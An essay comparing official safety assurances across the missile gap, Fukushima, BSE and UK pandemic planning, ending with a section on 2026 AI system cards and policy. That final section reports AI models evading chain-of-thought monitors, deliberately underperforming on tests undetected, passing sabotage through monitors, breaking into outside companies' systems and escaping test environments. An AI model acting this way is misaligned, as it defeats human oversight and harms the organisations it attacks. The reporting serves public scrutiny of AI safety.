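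Official forecasts made matters worse for President Eisenhower. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within two or three years of fielding its first. The United States planned to have far fewer by then, so critics began to speak of a "missile gap". The columnist Joseph Alsop published alarming year-by-year comparisons in 1958, and Senators Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy took up the issue.

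Eisenhower had two reasons for confidence. The United States had a large lead in bombers, so a shortage of missiles would not by itself leave it weaker overall. Photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had flown secretly over the Soviet Union since 1956, also showed no large deployment of ICBMs. But the flights covered only part of the country, so they could not rule out missiles elsewhere. Publishing the photographs would have revealed the illegal flights and probably ended them.

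His confidence thus rested partly on his judgement of incomplete evidence, and his agencies did not fully share it. As late as 1960, their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 ranged from about 50 to about 200. The highest forecast came from the air force, which was also asking for more missiles. A well-informed citizen could reasonably have believed the critics.

The administration's attempts to correct the record also drew suspicion. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, gave Congress lower forecasts and explained that they reflected what the Soviet Union would probably build instead of what it could build. The change was sensible, since the Soviet Union had not built missiles as fast as its factories allowed. But critics accused the administration of changing the method to get a more comfortable answer. The same month General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force,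 said publicly that about 300 Soviet missiles could virtually wipe out America's ability to retaliate.

Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign and won by about 113,000 votes. Almost any issue might have decided an election that close, so the result cannot show how much the missile gap mattered. Christopher Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), argued that the issue also supported Kennedy's broader argument that Eisenhower's tight budgets were holding back the economy. Some of the demand for missiles was therefore a demand for government spending and jobs, and better information about Soviet forces would not have removed it.

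In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that he had found no missile gap. The White House denied it after the story appeared. Photographs from the first spy satellites then settled the question. On 21 September 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for ICBMs that could reach the United States, down from its June estimate of 50 to 100. Later evidence suggests there were about four.

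So Eisenhower's claim about overall strength was correct, but it did not reduce demand for preparedness. Even so, annual defence spending rose only from about $45 billion in 1957 to $48 billion in 1960, more slowly than the economy grew, because Eisenhower, a popular president with long military experience, resisted larger increases. He did speed up some missile programmes and approve measures to get bombers off the ground more quickly. The bomber measures were useful even without a missile gap, since the Gaither committee was right that bombers parked close together were vulnerable to surprise attack.

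Demand for missiles also continued after the evidence for it was gone. In March 1961, after McNamara's remark, Kennedy asked Congress to increase the planned fleet of submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles from 19 to 29. The September estimate did not reverse the expansion, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The false alarm was only one cause of the expansion, along with tension over Berlin and pressure from the air force.

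### What differed

Whether an assurance calmed people did not depend on whether it was true. Baldwin's mistaken forecast satisfied several leading politicians on the evening he gave it, while Eisenhower's correct claim did not reassure his opponents. Truth did affect the consequences of believing an assurance. Americans could have avoided some unnecessary spending if they had believed Eisenhower, but Britain would have entered the war with a weaker air force if the whole of Parliament had relied on Baldwin's forecast and stopped the expansion.

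Neither public could inspect the evidence, but events could more easily contradict Baldwin. He had predicted a margin of nearly 50 percent by a particular date, and within four months Hitler's claim put that prediction in doubt. Eisenhower's statement about overall strength included no number or date, so nothing that happened in the next three years could prove him right. A precise assurance is therefore more useful to the public, but it is also riskier for the speaker. The British government came to avoid that risk. On 7 May 1935 an MP asked for a published comparison of British and German first-line aircraft, and the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, declined to provide one in that form.

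Luck was part of the reason Baldwin's forecast came into question so soon. Hitler exaggerated the strength of his air force to intimidate other governments, which encouraged Britain to build more aircraft. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made similar boasts about his missiles, which strengthened Eisenhower's critics. If the two leaders had hidden their forces or described them accurately, official reassurance might have lasted longer in Britain and worked better in the United States.

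In both countries the opposition also had its own figures, so officials were not the only source of information. Churchill could question Baldwin's arithmetic because civil servants and officers were helping him. In March 1934 Baldwin had tried to end an argument by pledging that Britain would no longer be inferior in the air to any country within striking distance. The pledge became a standard by which MPs could judge the government, and Churchill was still quoting it in November 1936.

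But an opposition's own figures can be wrong, and its informants may have a financial interest. One of Symington's main sources was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. Figures from outside the government kept up the pressure for preparedness in both countries, but they did not show how much either country needed.

In 1936 Churchill proposed that six to eight experienced MPs from all parties settle such disputes by questioning ministers in private. They would then publish a short report either reassuring the House or recommending improvements. Baldwin did not take up the idea, but he offered to meet Churchill's group again in private and extended the offer to Labour.

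Private briefings were a weak substitute. When Kennedy asked Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, about the missile balance during the 1960 campaign, Dulles told him that the Pentagon was the proper authority, and Kennedy kept talking about the gap.

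## Disaster inquiries: nuclear power, BSE and pandemics

Baldwin and Eisenhower addressed opponents who had their own figures. Disaster inquiries reveal more about the officials, managers and inspectors who are responsible for protection and may come to believe the public assurances about it. Inquiries can also show what an organisation does when better protection would contradict what it has already told the public.

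After the Fukushima accident, Japan's Cabinet, its parliament, a private foundation and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), each set up an inquiry. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), which compares the four reports, says the sponsors deeply mistrusted one another and expected each other's findings to be biased. Yet the three inquiries outside TEPCO all concluded that better preparation could have prevented the accident, while TEPCO's own maintained that nobody could have anticipated such a large tsunami.

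### How the belief in absolute safety affected preparation

The Cabinet's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), used the term "myth of safety" for the assumption among power companies and the government that Japan could not have a severe accident, one that seriously damages a reactor core. The private inquiry traced the belief to the 1950s, when the government began promoting nuclear power as a "dream energy". Supporters of nuclear power dismissed the Chernobyl disaster as irrelevant because they considered Japanese technology superior. They treated the 1999 accident at Tokaimura, in Japan, as a problem for its operator alone.

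Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), found that regulators and power companies had loudly maintained that nuclear safety was "guaranteed", and so shared an interest in avoiding any rule or finding that might lead to a shutdown or a lawsuit. The commission traced the effects of this on three kinds of preparation.

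Severe-accident measures are the equipment and procedures for limiting the damage once a plant's normal safety systems have failed. In 1991 a panel of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body, left these measures to the power companies. The companies planned for problems inside the plant, such as operator error, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the equipment they installed for severe accidents was weaker than the equipment for normal operation. The parliamentary commission concluded that regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. When regulators began to favour compulsory measures in 2010, the companies lobbied to delay them. During the Fukushima accident, workers had to read by flashlight from a manual with missing diagrams.

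The belief in safety explains the weak tsunami defences less well, because TEPCO and the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. That year, according to the private inquiry, TEPCO engineers presented a simulation of a larger tsunami than the company had previously assumed, and senior officials rejected it as "academic". Managers who had seen the simulation could hardly think such a tsunami impossible, but they could still tell themselves it was too unlikely to justify the expense. TEPCO argued both that the probability was low and that calculations of probability were too uncertain to act on. In March 2011 the water rose to about 14 metres above sea level, 4 metres above the ground on which the reactor buildings stood.

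NISA did not publish or record its instructions to reconsider the tsunami assumptions. This part of the case best fits the critics' claim about public pressure, because residents could not campaign for a higher sea wall if they had heard only that the plant was safe and had no way to learn of the regulator's doubts.

In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its emergency guidelines to match new international standards. According to the National Diet's commission, the safety commission feared that residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe would worry if they were now told they needed more protection. Their worries might also have strengthened opposition to a project to use plutonium fuel in existing reactors. The new standards included a zone close to each plant where people would take precautions early, but the Japanese guidelines never directly adopted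 it. The private inquiry also found that the authorities had avoided evacuation drills for fear of making people anxious about nuclear power.

Planners of the national drills left out severe accidents and accidents that coincided with a natural disaster. The parliamentary commission judged that officials held these drills largely for show. In its survey of evacuees, fewer than 15 percent of the 10,633 respondents reported any evacuation training for a nuclear disaster, and fewer than 10 percent said that anyone had explained that an accident was possible. Respondents were answering from memory a year later, and only half of the households that received the survey replied, but the figures fit what happened during the evacuation. When the government ordered the first evacuation, within 3 kilometres of the plant, only 20 percent of residents of the host town knew about the accident. About half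 the residents of the town of Namie fled at first to places with high radiation. Sixty patients died that month from complications of evacuating hospitals and nursing homes.

The Nuclear Safety Commission held back from improving preparedness because it expected better preparation to increase public opposition. This reverses the order of events in the critics' claim, in which reassurance first reduces public pressure and preparedness then suffers. The assurances had not removed the opposition, and they had made honest preparation harder to explain.

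The Cabinet's committee also described how people who are completely confident in a reactor tend to become lax about everything that would matter only if it failed. For example, the emergency centre from which officials should have directed the local response lost its electricity in the earthquake. It also had no air filters against radiation, which an engineer who had seriously imagined a release would have fitted first.

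### TEPCO's admission

TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami drew public criticism. In October 2012 the company published a new policy for reforming its nuclear business (TEPCO, 2012), which contradicted the claim. *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) reported that the company admitted knowing its defences against natural disasters were insufficient. TEPCO had feared that new severe-accident measures "could spread concern in the siting community" (the people living near a plant) about the safety of existing plants. According to Energy Daily, the company had taken severe-accident measures in 2002 and none since, because of how local people would see them.

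TEPCO's admission comes close to direct evidence that an organisation may reject a safety measure because the measure would contradict its own assurance. The admission also carried a legal risk for TEPCO, since people seeking compensation could cite it as evidence of negligence. But the company wrote the document after the accident, while outside experts were reviewing its nuclear business, and it needed to show that it had changed.

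TEPCO was also afraid of more than worried neighbours. The Register (2012) quoted passages from the document about lawsuits and about an immediate shutdown if TEPCO disclosed its tsunami studies. DW reported that executives feared adding momentum to the anti-nuclear movement. A company that had always been frank about the risks would still have lost money during a shutdown and might still have faced lawsuits. The admission therefore shows that earlier reassurance could be a reason for doing nothing, but not that TEPCO would have acted without it.

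### Capture, cost and luck

The Japanese inquiries identified other causes besides the belief in safety. The National Diet of Japan's commission gave at least as much weight to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. NISA, the nuclear regulator, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the companies had far more money and technical knowledge than their regulators. The commission also found that TEPCO's managers focused more on cutting costs as nuclear power became less profitable.

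Regulatory capture could have led to weak rules even if nobody had promised absolute safety. It could also have led to the promises, because a regulator that depends on an industry has good reason to repeat the industry's claims. If so, banning the phrase "absolutely safe" would have changed little.

The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations also gave more ordinary reasons. Experts had a standard method for estimating the risk from earthquakes but not from tsunamis, and staff were already busy with earthquake checks. The committee called the government's earlier decisions about earthquakes and tsunamis off Fukushima "reasonable to a certain extent". However, as *Lessons From Fukushima* points out, the committee never explained how the myth of safety arose.

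The failure to complete the earthquake checks and reinforcement is hard to blame on a lack of knowledge. Under guidelines issued in 2006, TEPCO had to reassess its reactors by June 2009. It learned that many of them needed reinforcement, then moved its own deadline to January 2016 without telling the public. By the time of the accident, it had not reinforced any of the three reactors that melted down. NISA knew the work was necessary but did not enforce the deadline.

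Only the parliamentary commission discussed two other nuclear plants on the same coast, Onagawa and Tokai Daini, and it did so briefly. The tsunami reached both, and the commission called it a "lucky coincidence" that neither had a major accident. Their operators worked under the same regulators and national assurances as TEPCO. The belief in safety may therefore explain why Japanese plants in general were poorly prepared, but it cannot explain why only some melted down.

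### Warnings of a new safety myth

Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which issued much stricter standards. Ten years after the accident, another group of investigators examined whether the old belief had gone. Suzuki, in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion to their review, warned of the "birth of a new 'safety myth'". He compared the new rules to homework that the regulator sets and the company completes, after which everyone concludes that the plant is safe. Nobody is then responsible for a danger that the regulator has overlooked. Power company executives told the reviewers that once a plant met the requirements, neither companies nor the regulator saw a need for further improvement.

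Sekiya, in *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, found the same problem in evacuation planning. During its review of one plant, the regulator confirmed an assumption that a damaged reactor would release 5.6 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium-137. Fukushima Daiichi released about 15,000, roughly 2,700 times as much. A former Cabinet Office official told the reviewers that the regulator had returned to zero-risk thinking. The regulator does not assess evacuation plans in its safety reviews, whereas its American counterpart submits such plans to the federal emergency agency.

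Planners who assume a smaller release aren't necessarily complacent, because an accident will release less if the new pumps, filters and power supplies work. But an evacuation plan exists for the case in which they fail, so planners who assume they will work repeat the mistake that the Cabinet's committee identified.

Suzuki also objected that the strict rules cost companies too much and that the regulator refused to discuss them on equal terms, so his argument is not simply a call for more protection. Shunichi Tanaka, the authority's first chairman, defended holding all such discussions in public because people would suspect private ones. The collusion that the parliamentary inquiry described gave him good reason to do so. The review provides interviews and examples but does not measure whether companies now try less hard, so it is better read as a warning than as proof that the myth has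 returned.

### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. In February 1989 scientists advising the government, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but added that if they were wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. In November 1989 the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the disease, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

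This ban was a serious precaution and went further than Southwood's group had recommended. The safety of beef now depended on slaughterhouse workers removing the banned organs completely.

In May 1990 the public learned that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might be able to cross between species. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, insisted that beef was safe and offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The government's chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, said beef was safe for everyone, including children and hospital patients. Some local authorities still took it off school menus. In December 1995 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from what was then in the food chain. That autumn, government vets making unannounced visits to slaughterhouses had found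 pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

The BSE Inquiry, chaired by the judge Nicholas Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk to humans was remote. The government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry concluded that its "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the risk proved to be real, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about other risks.

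The BSE inquiry found that the government's measures were sensible but not always prompt, well implemented or properly enforced. It concluded that many people carried out the measures less rigorously because they believed BSE did not threaten human life. It also found that the government had not told the people who enforced the precautions that there might be a risk to humans.

These findings support part of the critics' claim. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule exists to calm the public has less reason to remove the last piece of spinal cord than one who thinks the rule may save a life. The government spent money and political effort on a precaution while in effect telling the people who had to carry it out that it hardly mattered.

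But in its main conclusions, the inquiry attributed the lack of rigour to the belief without establishing how much of the belief came from ministers' statements. Workers could have formed it from the same scientific advice that ministers relied on. The damage may also have come from what officials left out rather than what they said. Ministers could have said beef was safe only because slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts, which would have reassured shoppers and told workers why their job mattered.

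The inquiry named other failings that had little to do with reassurance. Officials sometimes gave too little thought to how a policy would work in practice. In 1988, for example, they banned farmers from feeding cattle and sheep the remains of other cattle and sheep, which had been spreading the disease. They did not realise how little infected material it took to infect a cow, so they paid too little attention to mills that made cattle feed on the same equipment as feed for pigs and poultry. The inquiry rejected the popular explanation that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers. Belief in safety therefore seems to have weakened the BSE controls without the kind of regulatory capture that the Japanese commission found at Fukushima.

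Stricter enforcement of the 1989 ban would not have prevented every infection. In 1996 Dorrell attributed the first cases to beef that people had eaten before the ban. The inquiry did not estimate how many later infections would have been avoided if the banned organs had been completely removed.

### Influenza plans and international rankings

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. It concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

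Much of the confidence rested on plans for influenza. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources. Planners therefore concentrated on treating the sick and managing deaths, and paid little attention to mass testing, contact tracing or isolation.

Official estimates of risk supported this choice. The government's 2017 National Risk Register gave estimates of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths in Britain from an influenza pandemic and up to 100 from an outbreak of some other new infectious disease. Covid-19, which belonged to the second category, went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the country, but a minister who had accepted both estimates beforehand would sensibly have spent almost everything on influenza.

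International rankings added to the confidence. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, produced by two American organisations and the research arm of the Economist Group, placed Britain second of 195 countries, behind the United States, and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic. Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that he had taken considerable reassurance from international assessments, which turned out to be wrong.

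The index came from outside the government, so ministers had reason to find it more credible than their own department's praise. But its researchers relied on public information, such as laws and published plans, so a country with a detailed plan for the wrong disease could score well. They also warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only 40 out of 100, so Britain could rank second without being ready.

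The index appeared about three months before the virus reached Britain, and Hancock told MPs in January 2020 that the country was always well prepared for such outbreaks. Both came too late to have caused the earlier failures to prepare. At most, they prolonged a confidence that had developed over many years, at a time when a few extra weeks of preparation would have been valuable.

The government also had evidence that it was overconfident. In October 2016 it held Exercise Cygnus, a large rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Most of their 22 recommendations were still incomplete in June 2020, and the government did not publish their report until that October. As with NISA's doubts about the tsunami, campaigners could not press the government to fix weaknesses they did not know about,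 but officials knew about them and still left much of the work undone.

The inquiry gave several reasons for this. Responsibility for emergencies was spread across a confusing number of organisations. Officials stopped some pandemic work to prepare for a possible no-deal Brexit. Ministers received too narrow a range of scientific advice and did not question it enough. Limited funding left hospitals and public health services with little capacity for a surge of patients, though the inquiry treated funding levels as a matter for elected politicians. Belief in British readiness made it easier to postpone the work, but a government that knew it was unready might still have put Brexit and the budget first.

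Few people in Britain now think central government is ready for a major emergency; in a government-commissioned survey of 10,000 people, only 19 percent did. If reassurance were the main obstacle to preparedness, such low confidence should produce strong demand for improvement. But the figure doesn't measure demand, and people who distrust the government may also doubt that asking it for more would achieve anything, as Edelman argued. The figure also can't show that the pandemic caused the distrust without a comparable survey from before 2020.

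### Studying only the failures

Inquiries have obtained evidence that no survey or experiment could. The National Diet of Japan's commission had to use its legal powers to get proof that regulators had asked power companies for reasons to ignore long blackouts. It also reported that the Nuclear Safety Commission privately feared alarming residents. Without such evidence, an outsider would have seen only that the guidelines had not changed, and could have blamed the delay on bureaucracy.

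The inquiries did not always gather their evidence separately, which makes their agreement less persuasive. TEPCO's senior executives refused to speak to the private inquiry, so it relied heavily on the Cabinet committee's interim report for its account of technical events.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem, because inquiries are held only after disasters. Suppose 1,000 organisations are responsible for some danger, and 900 of them say their defences are adequate. If reassurance makes no difference and 10 percent of all the organisations have a disaster, 90 of the 100 disasters will follow an assurance. If reassurance doubles the risk, so that 10 percent of the 900 have a disaster but only 5 percent of the other 100 do, 90 of the 95 disasters will follow an assurance. Someone who read every inquiry report would therefore find an assurance in 90 percent of cases if reassurance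 were harmless and in about 95 percent if it doubled the risk. To tell the difference, they would need to know how many organisations gave assurances and had no disaster.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge earlier decisions. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended judged that outcome more likely than those who were not. Investigators of a flooded nuclear plant likewise read every old tsunami study knowing that the flood happened, and they do not examine the warnings about disasters that never came.

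Some inquiries try to correct for hindsight. Phillips's terms of reference required him to consider what people knew at the time, which may be why he criticised the campaign of reassurance but found that most of those involved emerged with credit. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations deliberately took the opposite approach. It called the government's decisions partly reasonable, but then asked whether any option could have reduced the damage even slightly. That is a good way to find improvements but a poor way to decide whether earlier confidence was unjustified, because after any disaster someone can name a measure that would have helped.

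Inquiries also rarely ask what would have happened without the reassurance. The private inquiry into Fukushima noted that public fears about safety could have made it hard to find communities willing to accept reactors. If officials had spoken frankly from the 1960s, Japan might have built fewer nuclear plants rather than better-protected ones, so the main effect of the assurances may have been to get the plants built. With BSE, franker statements might have made slaughterhouse workers more careful, or might only have stopped people buying beef.

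Investigators could answer such questions better by studying comparable places that escaped disaster. They could compare the sea walls, backup generators and evacuation drills at Fukushima Daiichi with those at coastal nuclear plants in countries whose regulators openly discussed severe accidents. If those plants had similar weaknesses, cost or ignorance would explain the weaknesses better than reassurance. The Covid-19 Inquiry made a limited comparison of this kind when it considered East Asian countries that had faced earlier coronavirus outbreaks. South Korea, for example, had expanded its testing and contact tracing after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in 2015. This suggests that a recent failure can create pressure to prepare, but it does not establish whether Britain would have prepared similarly if its ministers had been less confident.

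## Observation of AI companies: safety assurances and the political response

Inquiries study disasters that have already happened, whereas the record of AI companies is still developing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published long system cards for new models, and both disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September they and four other companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

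### What the system cards assert

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, gave Astra the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI assigned the rating under its own safety framework. On 7 August, it had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities, citing internal tests and expert assessments. The rating makes the card more credible, but it also advertises a powerful product, so it is less damaging to OpenAI than most admissions of danger would be.

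The reassuring claims in the card are mostly comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls Astra "better aligned", meaning it is more likely to behave as people intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect the model. The success rate of the model's defences rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, making failures about 18 times rarer.

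These comparisons don't establish that the defences are adequate. If customers gave Astra three times as many tasks as Sol, Astra would still produce 50 percent more flags in total at half the rate. At the failure rate in the test, an agent that encountered 10,000 hidden instructions would follow about 21 of them. OpenAI conveys that the defences are adequate mainly by releasing the model.

The rating does commit OpenAI to some precautions. Its framework requires safeguards for Astra even when only the company's own staff use the model, and OpenAI lists encryption of the model's files, tighter access, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The company also plans to share more about its monitoring and is still investigating one of the weaknesses it found, but it gives no date or target for either. Such promises resemble Eisenhower's claim about overall strength, which no event could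 quickly prove or disprove.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card, includes that weakness among its seven main points. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage.

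A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that could not hide its effort. However, these results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

OpenAI also revised the card after publication. On 9 September it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also removed a chart it thought could confuse readers. On 22 September it corrected its results on a health test that it had set up wrongly. These changes count in OpenAI's favour, but people who had read the card in the first week would have missed them.

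Anthropic also relies on comparisons between models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, the company said it had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". It added that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. If Anthropic underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it may also have underestimated the risk from Opus 5.

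About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. In its September card for two newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed one of its assessments to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". This admission adds to the company's credibility, but Anthropic's routine testing had not changed its view before the incidents did.

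In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi described who makes these judgements at Anthropic. One internal team tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and another criticises the results before they go to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Outside organisations also contribute, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the final decision.

Companies may sound more alarmed when they write for investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is compatible with a low risk rating for one model, because a prospectus also has to cover future products, and companies list every serious risk partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, someone who read only the prospectus would probably want more protection than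 someone who read only the July system card.

### Safeguards inside the company

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing on 29 September that the danger may begin before a model's release. He said that companies internally use models that "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that lack safeguards the public versions have (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not say which.

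Both companies have acknowledged such gaps. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its monitoring also did not flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said the Claude models that hacked three companies were running without the monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect dangerous activity) that it uses on public versions.

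Developers can have a good reason to switch safeguards off. OpenAI ran many of the safety tests in the Astra card without its outer layers of protection to find out how the model itself behaves. During those tests, the test environment alone has to contain the model. A public assurance about several layers of safeguards can therefore be true of the product customers use but irrelevant to an accident inside the company.

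Some of Chan's complaint may already have been out of date. OpenAI said it had introduced new internal controls after the Hugging Face incident. Its monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task, and Astra models must pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new rules. These controls would address much of the complaint if they work. But three weeks after describing them, the company disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months.

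Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company's public assurances had not stopped staff from asking for more preparedness. The failure was in how managers responded to the warnings, as it was at TEPCO when senior officials dismissed their engineers' tsunami simulation.

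### Pledges, disclosures and government action

Voluntary AI safety pledges began well before these incidents. On 21 July 2023, when regulators were under pressure to act, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight such commitments to the White House. These included testing their models before release and sharing information about risks.

A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) rated the companies' progress on testing as good and found that information-sharing needed more work. Overall, it found no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the companies' replies, said it was unclear whether they would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

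The commitments did not satisfy the White House, which expanded on them in an executive order and continued to call on Congress to legislate. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by their first anniversary, but that is weak evidence that the commitments forestalled one, since Congress often fails to legislate on subjects on which companies have made no promises.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

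The table lists the main pledges, disclosures and government actions in order.

| Date | Assurance or pledge | Disclosed failure or weakness | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make eight voluntary commitments | | The White House later issues an executive order expanding on them |
| December 2025 | | | President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws |
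| February 2026 | Anthropic weakens its pledge to pause development | | |
| June 2026 | | | Trump creates a voluntary scheme for early government access to models; the Five Eyes cyber agencies warn businesses to assume breaches |
| July 2026 | Anthropic says Fable 5 poses "very low alignment risk" | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their agents broke into outside systems | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
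| September 2026 | OpenAI publishes the Astra card; six companies sign the White House accord | OpenAI discloses another escape and pauses training | The White House hosts the signing and proposes no new law |
| October 2026 | | | A British minister calls a major breach "likely, if not inevitable" |
| November 2026 | | | Democrats win both chambers of Congress; a bill for compulsory model reviews enters the House |
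| December 2026 | The accord's signatories set dates for auditors and controls | AI companies report discoveries that affect some encryption | US agencies warn about encryption but deny an immediate, widespread threat |

An entry in the right-hand column is not necessarily a response to the one before it. For example, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became public, too soon to have written the bill in response.

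### Did the accord take the place of a law?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, the accord makes self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Huo took it as a signal that the government would not regulate for now.

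Federal AI bills had stalled before the accord of 29 September, which suggests that the accord did not take the place of federal law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits, much like what companies promised in the accord.

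Some legislators asked for more after the accord. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. Gottheimer had announced the bill before the accord and did not drop it afterwards.

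The FRONTIER Act also became stricter in its treatment of state laws. Its sponsors wanted independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original version would have barred states from imposing new obligations in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, released a summary of a new version that would preserve stronger state laws.

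Democrats won both chambers in the election on 3 November, which could explain the change. The election could also hide an effect of the accord, because some Republicans may have lost interest in legislation after 29 September while Democrats gained more power to pass it.

The idea that the accord replaced a law fits the White House better than Congress. The administration had to respond to the failures, and an accord let it do so without asking for regulation. But Trump had opposed strict rules long before the accord. In December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The accord therefore looks more like a way to carry out an existing policy than a reason for adopting it.

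The administration had already taken a voluntary approach in its executive order of 2 June. Developers may give the government early access to their most powerful models, but the order authorises no compulsory licensing. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of access before a developer shared a model with other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allowed 30. Here companies argued directly for a weaker measure and did not need to convince the public that their models were safe.

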